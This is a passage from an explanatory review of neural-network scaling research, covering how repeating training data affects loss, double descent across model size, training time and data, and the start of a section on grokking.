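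The two copies had nearly the same soft error on new pictures, even though one had trained on a hundred times as many unique pictures as the other. This held for several standard kinds of network, and the two copies were often within 3% of each other across 500 randomly designed convolutional networks. The agreement lasted until the copy with reused pictures got fewer than 1% of its training set wrong. After that, it had almost no training errors left to correct and its test performance stayed flat, while the copy with fresh pictures could keep improving.

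A larger training set helped mainly by delaying this point. It also brought the two copies closer together at a given number of steps, but this effect was smaller. On this evidence, data size matters mostly because it determines how long training remains useful, and generalisation before that point depends on the number of steps.

In the same experiments, the two copies' test losses diverged widely, so the result does not extend to test loss, the usual measure for language models. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more certain, which also makes it more certain of its mistakes on new pictures. If the probability it gives to the right answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the soft error rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues also found larger gaps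 with small training sets and without data augmentation, which slightly alters each picture each time the network trains on it.

### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the loss directly. They trained about 400 language models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then extended the Chinchilla law by replacing D, the number of tokens processed, with the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They call this the effective data, D′:

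D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at 15.4. The formula assumes that the model learns a fixed share of what it has not yet learned from the text on each pass, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. Training for four epochs processes 400 billion tokens, which are as useful as 373 billion fresh ones. Training for 40 epochs processes 4 trillion tokens, which are only as useful as 1.52 trillion fresh ones. This equivalent number of fresh tokens, called the effective data, cannot exceed 16.4 times the unique data, or 1.64 trillion tokens in this example, however many times the model repeats the text. Going from 4 epochs to 40 multiplies the effective data by about four, but going from 40 to 400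 adds only 8%.

The first few repeats are thus nearly as good as new text. In a direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained once on 178 billion tokens. By contrast, the model in the European Commission's annex was trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or ten trillion in total, which by the formula is equivalent to only about one trillion new tokens.

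Muennighoff and colleagues used a similar formula for model size, in which parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data also lose value. The constant for parameters is only 5.3, so they lose value faster than repeated tokens do. A developer who is short of text should therefore use most of any extra compute for more epochs and the rest for a larger model. In one test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model trained this way beat one sized by the Chinchilla law, despite having 27% fewer parameters.

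Under these formulas, extra epochs and parameters can stop reducing the loss but can never raise it. In the experiments they sometimes did raise it, and in some runs, including runs of 44 epochs, the loss started to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the runs they could identify as overfitted when they estimated the constants, so the value for 40 epochs applies only to a model that has not started to overfit.

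### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

The compute available for training grows much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) therefore looked for the lowest loss a developer could reach with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Most of its experiments used 200 million tokens of web text.

With the usual training recipe, a model with 300 million parameters improved for a while with repeated passes over the data, then got worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs and the learning rate tuned for each size.

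Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details that appear in only a few examples. The usual value is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that the best values were far higher when they tuned it together with the other settings.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
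| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily towards a floor of 3.43 as model size increased. The exponent was 1.02, so doubling the parameters roughly halved the distance to the floor. This is higher than the Chinchilla exponent for model size, which is about 0.34, but it does not mean that parameters had become more valuable overall. The model with 300 million parameters already had a loss of 3.57, so even unlimited parameters would have removed only another 0.14. A steep approach to a floor is typical when data is the scarce resource, although the theory of Bahri and colleagues predicts an exponent of about 0.5 for parameters in that case. The estimate of 1.02 is also uncertain because it comes from fitting three constants to four model sizes.

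Kim and colleagues got below this floor with ensembles, in which several models trained separately on the same text combine their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training text. Combining three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to get below the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the lowest loss that Kim and colleagues estimated for each approach.

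| Approach with 200 million unique tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual recipe, best model | 3.75 |
| One model, strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the whole ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models with unlimited parameters | 3.17 |

An ensemble worked best with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as were best for a single model. These settings make each member overfit more, but averaging removes some of the errors that the members do not share. In the one-pass experiments of Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, a single wide network beat an average of many narrow ones. The best way to use extra parameters therefore seems to depend on whether the developer has run out of data.

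The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result in the last row. That figure depends on two successive extrapolations, but the gain is large even without them. The best ensemble actually trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match it.

A small model can also achieve much of the gain. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. Even when a single model of that size generated the text, the new model's loss was about 3.43. Extra training compute thus lowered the loss without new human text or a larger final model, though the improvement came from generated text rather than further passes over the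 original.

In repeats of the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the best achievable loss fell as a power law in unique data. The exponent was 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes: the usual one, strong weight decay, and large ensembles. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 19 times as much unique data. The better recipes reduced the unique data needed for a given loss by a roughly constant factor, but did not change the rate at which loss fell with more data.

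This conflicts with the dense feature model, which predicts a larger exponent for data a model can reuse than for data it trains on only once. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for data used once is 0.37. The conflict is not strong evidence against the theory, because the new exponents come from only four dataset sizes and partly from extrapolated losses.

### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a law in which repetition can raise the loss. Repeated tokens count in full as data, but each repeat also adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version adds just one constant, P, to the Chinchilla law:

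L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, N/U. A large model has more capacity to memorise, and a small dataset is easier to memorise.

With the study's constants, each repeat adds about 0.03 nats to the loss of a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Loss from limited data | Penalty for repetition | Sum |
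|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The loss is lowest after about eight epochs, and by 16 epochs it has risen back to its level after four. For a model twice as large, the best number of epochs falls to about five. A version of the law with four constants gives a smaller penalty at eight epochs, 0.135 nats, but the penalty then rises faster, so the best number of epochs is still about eight.

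To estimate the constants, Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The runs that repeated data used 25 to 500 million parameters, 50 to 800 million unique tokens, and 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 epochs. The simplest version of the law explained 95% of the variation in loss among these runs, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. The new law also fitted the runs from Muennighoff and colleagues better, including runs of up to 64 epochs.

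A law can fit old runs well and still lead to a poor choice of model. Lovelace and colleagues therefore took three combinations of unique data and compute, used each law to choose a model for each combination, and trained those models. They used the four-constant version of their own law. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Operations | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
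|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
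| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law gave the best model each time, and these models also did best on a set of 19 language tasks. The last comparison is the most impressive because the recommended model was nearly twice the size of any in the original experiments. The Chinchilla law clearly failed in that comparison, since following its recommendation at twice the compute, with the same 500 million tokens, made the perplexity worse, 20.44 instead of 18.95.

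The new law recommends larger models and fewer epochs, while Muennighoff and colleagues recommended the reverse. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for training without repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from Hoffmann and colleagues, who prepared the same text collection differently. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the earlier study's own single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%.

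The discount on extra parameters had mostly been compensating for this error. With the corrected constants, the discount's own constant rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, so extra parameters hardly lose any value, and the recommendation changed to larger models. However, the earlier test with 25 billion unique tokens favoured the smaller model, and the new tests used at most 500 million, so the best balance may differ at larger scale.

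Stronger weight decay makes the penalty much smaller. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, which doubles the best number of epochs in the example above to about 16. Strong weight decay raised the loss when the model saw each token only once, so it is worth using only when the developer has enough compute to repeat the data many times. With 250 million tokens and ordinary weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations slightly worsened the perplexity, from 22.9 to 23.1. With strong weight decay, the same increase improved it from 21.7 to 20.3.

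The effective-data formula also works much better with strong weight decay, where it explains 95% of the variation among runs that repeat data. Its description of repeats as gradually losing value is therefore reasonable for a well-regularised model, but not for one trained with the usual settings.

### Larger datasets tolerate more repetition

In the effective-data formula, four epochs are worth 3.73 times the unique data, whether the dataset has a million tokens or a trillion. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that this multiple depends on the size of the dataset. They studied linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and calculated how much fresh data would match a given number of passes over a fixed dataset.

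At first, each pass over the data helped almost as much as the same amount of fresh data. The benefit then levelled off at a limit that was higher for larger datasets. The limit grew with the logarithm of the dataset size in one version of the problem, and as a power of that size in another.

The second version gives an intuitive reason for this. Each example contains one feature, and features later on the list are both rarer and weaker. A model has to see a weak feature many times to learn it. Repeating the data makes this possible if the feature occurs in the dataset at least once. A larger dataset contains more of these rare, weak features, so the model has more left to learn from further passes. In a simulation, the limit grew as the dataset size to the power 0.28, close to the predicted 2/7. At that rate, ten times the data raises the limit by a factor of about 1.9.

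Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The benefit of repetition fell to 75% of that of fresh data after about four epochs for the smallest dataset and about six for the largest. The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small and estimated from five datasets. These runs also kept the learning rate constant. In the first version of the linear problem, lowering the rate during training improves the one-pass result so much that the limit on useful repetition no longer grows with the dataset.

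The effect of repeating data also depends on the kind of data and the training task. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The same scaling laws held over tens of epochs with negligible overfitting, even on 1% of their training set of 34 million molecules, though networks without built-in rotational symmetry needed data augmentation for this. One likely reason for the difference from language is that the atoms' positions determine the forces, whereas the next word in a text is partly unpredictable, and memorising it doesn't help a model with other texts. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the effective-data formula to diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, and finds that they do better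 than next-token models when data is scarce.

### Repetition in fine-tuning

Repetition can even be better than new data in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an already trained model further on examples of a particular behaviour. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions in which another model reasons at length before it answers. They fixed training at 51,200 steps of one example each and varied the number of different examples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

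| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

All three models did much better when trained for the same amount of time on an eighth or a sixteenth of the examples. The gains stopped at about the point where the model could reproduce nearly all of its training text, and after that the two Qwen models got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate for the run with 51,200 different examples, so the settings did not favour repetition.

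Much of the improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. In a separate experiment, models trained on worked solutions with wrong final answers often did as well as or better than models trained on correct ones. This suggests that the models were mainly learning how to set out and complete a long solution, which a few hundred examples can demonstrate.

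The loss on unseen solutions kept rising while the scores improved, so these runs would look like ordinary overfitting if judged by test loss. The result suggests that the limits on repetition found in the pretraining studies may not apply to every stage of training or every measure of success, though it does not contradict those studies.

### Are steps or unique data the limit?

Liu and Gore, like Liu and colleagues, treat the power law in data size as a by-product of one-pass training. They conclude that the number of training steps limits pretraining more fundamentally than the amount of unique data does. They also conclude that once a dataset is large and varied enough, more steps on the same data may keep lowering the loss.

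Their exponent of one third makes this claim testable. The table shows how much of the loss from limited training would remain if only the number of steps mattered, and how much would remain if repeated tokens lost value at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

| Epochs on the same data | Remaining if only steps matter | Remaining if repeats lose value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
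| 4 | 63% | 65% |
| 16 | 40% | 46% |
| 40 | 29% | 40% |
| 100 | 22% | 39% |

The two views are hard to distinguish after four epochs, so good results from a few repeats are only weak evidence for the claim. The views differ clearly by 40 epochs, and the measurements at best support the right-hand column. With ordinary weight decay, the loss eventually rises.

The theory's mechanism, the slow growth of the differences between a network's scores, may explain this. When a network trains on fresh text, larger differences lower the test loss because they reflect general patterns. When it trains on text it has already memorised, the differences can keep growing, but they now make the network more certain of what followed in those particular passages. The same process made test loss diverge in the image experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, while soft error stayed close.

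Kim and colleagues found stronger evidence against the claim. They tuned the number of epochs and did not limit compute, so a shortage of steps should not have limited their models' performance. The best achievable loss still followed a power law in the amount of unique data. If data size mattered only because it determined the number of steps, that power law should have disappeared.

Liu and Gore could reply that 1.6 billion tokens is not yet "large enough", which is hard to refute because they give no threshold. The tolerance for repetition that Yan and colleagues measured does grow with the dataset, but slowly. If their trend continued to ten trillion tokens, thousands of times the size of their largest dataset, repeated text would be worth 75% as much as fresh text after about 13 epochs. A developer with that much text could then train roughly ten times longer before the shortage of new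 text became a serious handicap. Until that point, the number of steps would be the tighter limit, as Liu and Gore suggest, but the amount of unique data would still determine when that point comes.

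## Test error that rises and falls again (double descent)

Too many passes over the same data can make the test loss rise. In some networks, the loss falls again if training continues, a pattern called double descent. The pattern can also appear as model size or data size grows, so some researchers have taken it as a sign that the three resources act alike. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to work from about three decades ago and shows that a linear model and a modern image network can have the same curve.

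### A peak along each axis

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, at many widths on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs and gave each training image a 15% chance of a wrong label. They chose the wrong labels once, so the labels stayed the same in every epoch.

As the networks got wider, the test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak was close to the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model is just able to fit its whole training set, including the wrong labels.

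Training time had a similar effect, but only in large networks, where test error fell, rose and fell again during a single run. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set by the end, test error fell and then rose, so they did best if training stopped early. In the smallest networks, test error kept falling.

The clearest case of more data making a model worse was translation from German to English. At some model sizes, a transformer trained on 18,000 examples had a higher test loss than one of the same size trained on 4,000. More often, the extra data did not help. For one range of convolutional networks trained on photographs, four times as many images did not improve the test error.

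Label noise makes the peaks larger. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern, describes the peak without added noise as small and easy to miss in its summary of the research. Without added noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in model size for the translation models and for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, but they found no peak in training time in any setting where they looked for one.

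### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a single explanation for double descent across model size, training time and data size. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, close to zero training error. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the number of steps. Using a larger network or training for longer raises the effective model complexity because the procedure can then fit more examples.

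Their hypothesis compares this number with n, the number of training examples. If the effective complexity is well below n or well above it, any change that increases it should lower the test error. If the two are about equal, increasing the complexity may lower or raise the test error.

Label noise and data augmentation make a training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak towards larger models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis is imprecise, because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled definition of "close to zero" (they used 10%) and could not say how wide the critical range is. Within that range, the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall, so the absence of a peak over training time in the noise-free experiments does not refute it.

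Adding parameters or training steps makes it easier for a model to fit its training data, whereas adding data makes it harder, because doing so raises n, the number that the effective complexity has to match. Suppose a training procedure can fit at most 10,000 images. With 5,000 images, it is well past the threshold. Doubling the data puts it right at the threshold, where the error peaks. It needs much more data to move well away from the peak, to where it can no longer fit all the images.

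More data also lowers the whole error curve, so a particular model gets worse only if the peak's shift towards larger models raises its error by more than the curve drops.

### An example that can be solved by hand

Linear regression shows why the error peaks at the threshold. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the following numbers to explain why more data can increase test error. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two inputs, so both true weights are 1. The two training examples both have errors in their outputs. The first has inputs −1 and 3 and a recorded output of 3 instead of 2. The second has inputs 0 and 1 and a recorded output of 0 instead of 1.

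Only one pair of weights, −3 and 0, fits both examples exactly, and it is far from the true weights. The next table adds cases on either side of the threshold. Where several sets of weights fit the data, the table uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, because gradient descent finds that set if it starts from zero. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the fitted and true weights.

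| Parameters | Examples | Learned weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (the first) | −0.3, 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | −3, 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 (one more, with inputs 1 and 1 and the correct output) | 0.61, 1.11 | 0.16 |
| 1 (for the second input) | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 (one more, for an irrelevant input with values 1 and 2) | 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 2.5 |

With two parameters, adding a second example makes the test error ten times as large, and adding a third almost removes it. With two examples, adding a second parameter raises the error and adding a third reverses most of the increase, even though the third input is unrelated to the output. The extra parameter gives the model other ways to fit the mistakes, including one with much smaller weights.

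Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the average error for random data. In their model, the output depends on D inputs plus noise with variance σ², and the learner uses a random selection of p of those inputs. If the squares of the true weights add up to 1 and p is at most n − 2, the expected squared error is

(1 − p/D + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

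The first factor is the part of the output that the chosen inputs cannot explain, and it shrinks as p grows. The second factor reflects the extra error from estimating p weights from n examples, and it becomes very large as p approaches n. Beyond the threshold, a different formula applies and the error falls again. The table gives the formulas' values for D = 100 and σ² = 0.04.

| Parameters, p | 40 examples | 80 examples | 160 examples |
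|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| 40 | Infinite | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 1.83 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 0.98 | 5.73 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.89 | Infinite | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Test error peaks at 40 parameters with 40 examples and at 80 parameters with 80 examples. With 160 examples there is no peak, because the model has too few inputs to reach the threshold. A model with 75 parameters gets almost six times worse when its data doubles from 40 to 80 examples, then improves when the data doubles again. Models with 20 or 100 parameters improve with each doubling.

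The first descent is missing here, since a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.04 and adding the first few random inputs only raises the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a case with both descents. With 1,000 parameters and little noise, the error above the unavoidable noise falls to 0.19 at 900 examples, climbs to about 1.0 at 990 and falls to 0.10 at 1,100. Before the threshold, each added example lowers the error by revealing more of the true weights, but also raises it by leaving the model less freedom to fit the noise with small weights.

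The largest model is not always best, even when test error falls a second time. When Belkin and colleagues let the learner add the most useful inputs first, the best model had no more parameters than examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found cases where the error falls after the threshold and later rises again as more parameters are added. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which the curve of test error against data size has two separate peaks, one due to label noise and the other to the network's nonlinearity.

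### The dispute over training time

These regression results all describe a model that has finished training, so they do not explain why test error peaks during training. Rohin Shah raised this objection early on. If the threshold account also held for training time, gradient descent would first have to memorise the noise in a harmful way and then, with further training, switch to a harmless one, which Shah found implausible. Regularisation could not explain the switch either, because it acts throughout training and does not begin at the threshold.

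Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause. In their linear model, each feature contributes its own U-shaped error curve:

U(t) = A × (1 − k)^(2t) + B × (1 − (1 − k)^t)²

A is the error from leaving the feature out, B is the error from noise once the model has fitted the feature completely, and k is the share of the remaining gap that each step closes. The error first falls as the model learns the feature, then rises as it fits the feature's noise. If one feature has a much larger k than another, their U-shaped error curves reach their lowest points at different times, and the sum of the two curves can fall, rise and fall again.

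In one of their examples, A is 2.25 for both features, while k is 0.05 for the fast feature and about 0.0011 for the slow one. The table assumes that B is 2 for both.

| Step | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

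Multiplying the step size for the slow feature by about 44 moves both low points to around step 16. The total error there is about 2.1, well below either dip in the original curve, and the second descent disappears.

This derivation assumes far more examples than parameters, so the model never gets near the interpolation threshold. Test error can therefore peak during training without the model crossing that threshold. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that different layers of real networks learn at different speeds. In a five-layer convolutional network, the early layers learned faster than the last one, while in ResNet-18 the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the layers' step sizes removed the peak in both networks and lowered the best error that early stopping could reach.

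Their convolutional network also differed from the threshold account in its variance, which is how much the predictions depend on the particular training set. As model size grows, variance typically rises to a peak and then falls, which produces the second descent. As this network trained, its variance kept rising.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar explanation using methods from statistical physics. In their linear model, the second descent begins when the model starts to fit slow features while already overfitting fast ones. They compared this model with a wide ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise and different amounts of weight decay. With little weight decay, test error descended twice. A medium amount gave a single U-shaped curve because it kept the slow features from being learned, and a large amount prevented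 overfitting of the fast features. The linear model matched the network only qualitatively.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, asked how much label noise is needed for test error to rise and fall again during training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels, repeating each setting with ten random starts. The peak in test error appeared only in wider networks and only above about 2.5% noise. At higher noise levels, test error still fell a second time but no longer went below its first low point, so stopping at that first low point was better.

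Stephenson and Lee removed the peak in two ways. Removing slow features from the images made the network generalise worse, as expected if those features are informative. Changing how the network trained left its test performance as good as before or better. They saw this as being in tension with the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, because longer training still raises effective complexity. But in their own linear model, double descent in time occurred only when the numbers of parameters and examples were similar. The threshold may therefore affect how visible the peak is even if it isn't the cause.

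*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) also links double descent to uneven learning. It trained networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. The test loss fell a second time when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. But the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large, which may have contributed to the result.

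*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examined the internal features of networks trained with label noise. While test accuracy was falling, a simple classifier trained on these features still did better than the network itself. The features were getting worse, and the network was also using them badly. Without label noise, both the peak in test error and these warning signs disappeared.

These experiments are good evidence that different learning speeds can cause the peak in test error over training time, because changing the speeds removes it. They don't explain the peak that appears as model size grows in a fully trained regression, where every feature has had unlimited time to be learned.

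### An attempt to reunite size and time

Boopathy and Fiete accept the explanation based on learning speeds and extend it to model size. Under their scale-time equivalence, a small network is like a large one early in training. If noise is easier to learn than the useful signal, a medium-sized network has learned the noise but not the signal, while a larger one has learned both. Test error then peaks at a medium size for the same reason that it peaks partway through training. Their formula for the error replaces time with the product of size and time.

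They proposed three tests, all using image classifiers, to distinguish this from the threshold account. The results agreed with their predictions but are less decisive than they seem.

In the first test, larger networks needed less data to generalise. Boopathy and Fiete argue that the threshold account predicts the opposite, because a larger model has its threshold at a larger dataset. But that prediction applies to networks trained to completion, and these were trained for a limited number of epochs. The larger networks may have got further in their training within that limit.

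The second test added wrong labels. The harm persisted or grew with model size and training time, but it was mostly confined to certain dataset sizes, and on two of the three image collections it almost vanished with the most data. This is the best evidence for their view, since under the threshold account noise should be most harmful near the threshold and less harmful in very large models. It also supports a narrower conclusion, that the effect of noise changes in the same way with model size and training time, but differently with dataset size.

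In the third test, the largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Boopathy and Fiete treat this as a departure from the threshold account, in which a larger model should always help once past the threshold. Hastie and colleagues found the same kind of rise in test error in ordinary linear regression, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

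A more basic problem is that, in the exact regression results, test error still peaks at a certain model size after unlimited training. If only the product of size and time mattered, a small network could always get past the peak by training longer, and no such peak would remain. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, medium-sized networks got worse late in training and had no second descent within 4,000 epochs. Those ResNet experiments also used Adam, the optimiser for which the trade-off between size and time did not hold consistently.

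Their account explains why the peak in test error is often small or missing as model size grows, since no peak forms if the network learns the signal before the noise. It could well apply to networks whose training is stopped early, but the threshold account is better supported for fully trained models.

### Whether more parameters mean more complexity

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) questioned the horizontal axis of the size curve. They repeated the 2019 experiments that gave double descent its name, focusing on methods other than neural networks.

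A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves. In the original experiment with decision trees, the researchers first made a single tree larger by adding leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so once it was fully grown, they added parameters by averaging several trees. The second descent began exactly at this switch. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed an ordinary U or L shape as leaves were added, and with a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only lowered the error. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

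Linear regression undergoes a similar hidden change at the threshold. Up to that point, each new parameter is one more quantity that the model fits to the data. Beyond it, a model with n examples still fits only n quantities, and the extra inputs only improve the quantities available to fit. Curth and colleagues measured how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts new examples. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped again.

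Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure depends implicitly on the test error, so it could never produce a double descent. Their own measure is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between a model's internal features for two inputs, averaged over pairs of inputs. If the features point the same way for every input, the model can only predict a constant and its complexity is 0. If they are all at right angles, the prediction for one input does not constrain the prediction for another, and the complexity is 1.

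With this measure, the second descent remained for random forests and regression on fixed random features, but disappeared for neural networks and boosted trees. In the networks, complexity eventually fell as the number of parameters grew, perhaps because a large network can adapt its features to the task and solve it in a simpler way. Allerbo and Schön traced the second descent in one of the original network experiments to a change in how the networks were initialised. Small networks had started from the weights of slightly smaller trained networks and large ones from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where the method changed.

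None of this removes the peak for a developer choosing the number of parameters, but it does weaken the analogy with training time. Part of the model-size curve comes from a change in what an extra parameter does, and an extra training step involves no such change.

### Why language models rarely show it

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and Hoffmann. They attribute this mainly to regularisation, through either an explicit penalty or early stopping.

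In the two-parameter regression, adding the sum of the squared weights to the training error as a penalty changes the learned weights from −3 and 0 to about −0.46 and 0.69, and the test error drops from 17 to 2.2. The model no longer fits the two wrong outputs exactly, so it does not need extreme weights. Hastie and colleagues proved that for regression with equally strong, independent inputs, the best penalty beats no penalty at every ratio of parameters to examples. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) makes a more general case for tuned penalties. The penalty has to be tuned because a weak one can leave part of the peak.

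Early stopping works in a similar way, by ending training before the model has fitted the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it removed most of their peaks, although ResNets on CIFAR-100 still showed one as model size increased. They never saw more data increase test error when training stopped at the best moment. Kaplan and colleagues used early stopping when they measured the effect of data size, so they were unlikely to see a peak.

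One-pass training keeps a language model away from the threshold because the model cannot return to a passage to memorise it, and its training set grows with every step. Chinchilla's final loss of nearly 2 nats per token is far from zero training error. In Nakkiran and colleagues' terms, the number of examples stays far above the model's effective complexity, and in that regime more parameters, steps or data should all help.

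Repeating a small dataset many times removes this protection. In that setting, Kim and colleagues needed much stronger weight decay to keep larger models improving, as the regression results would suggest.

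## Generalisation that comes late (grokking)

Grokking is an extreme case of improvement after overfitting. A network fits its training set perfectly, does little better than guessing on new examples for a very long time, and then learns to answer nearly all of them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic.

One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 34 × 3 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. There are 9,312 such equations, and the network trained on half of them. An arbitrary symbol stood for each number, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

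The network, which had about 400,000 parameters, got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps (about 110,000 passes over the training set) to do as well on the other equations.

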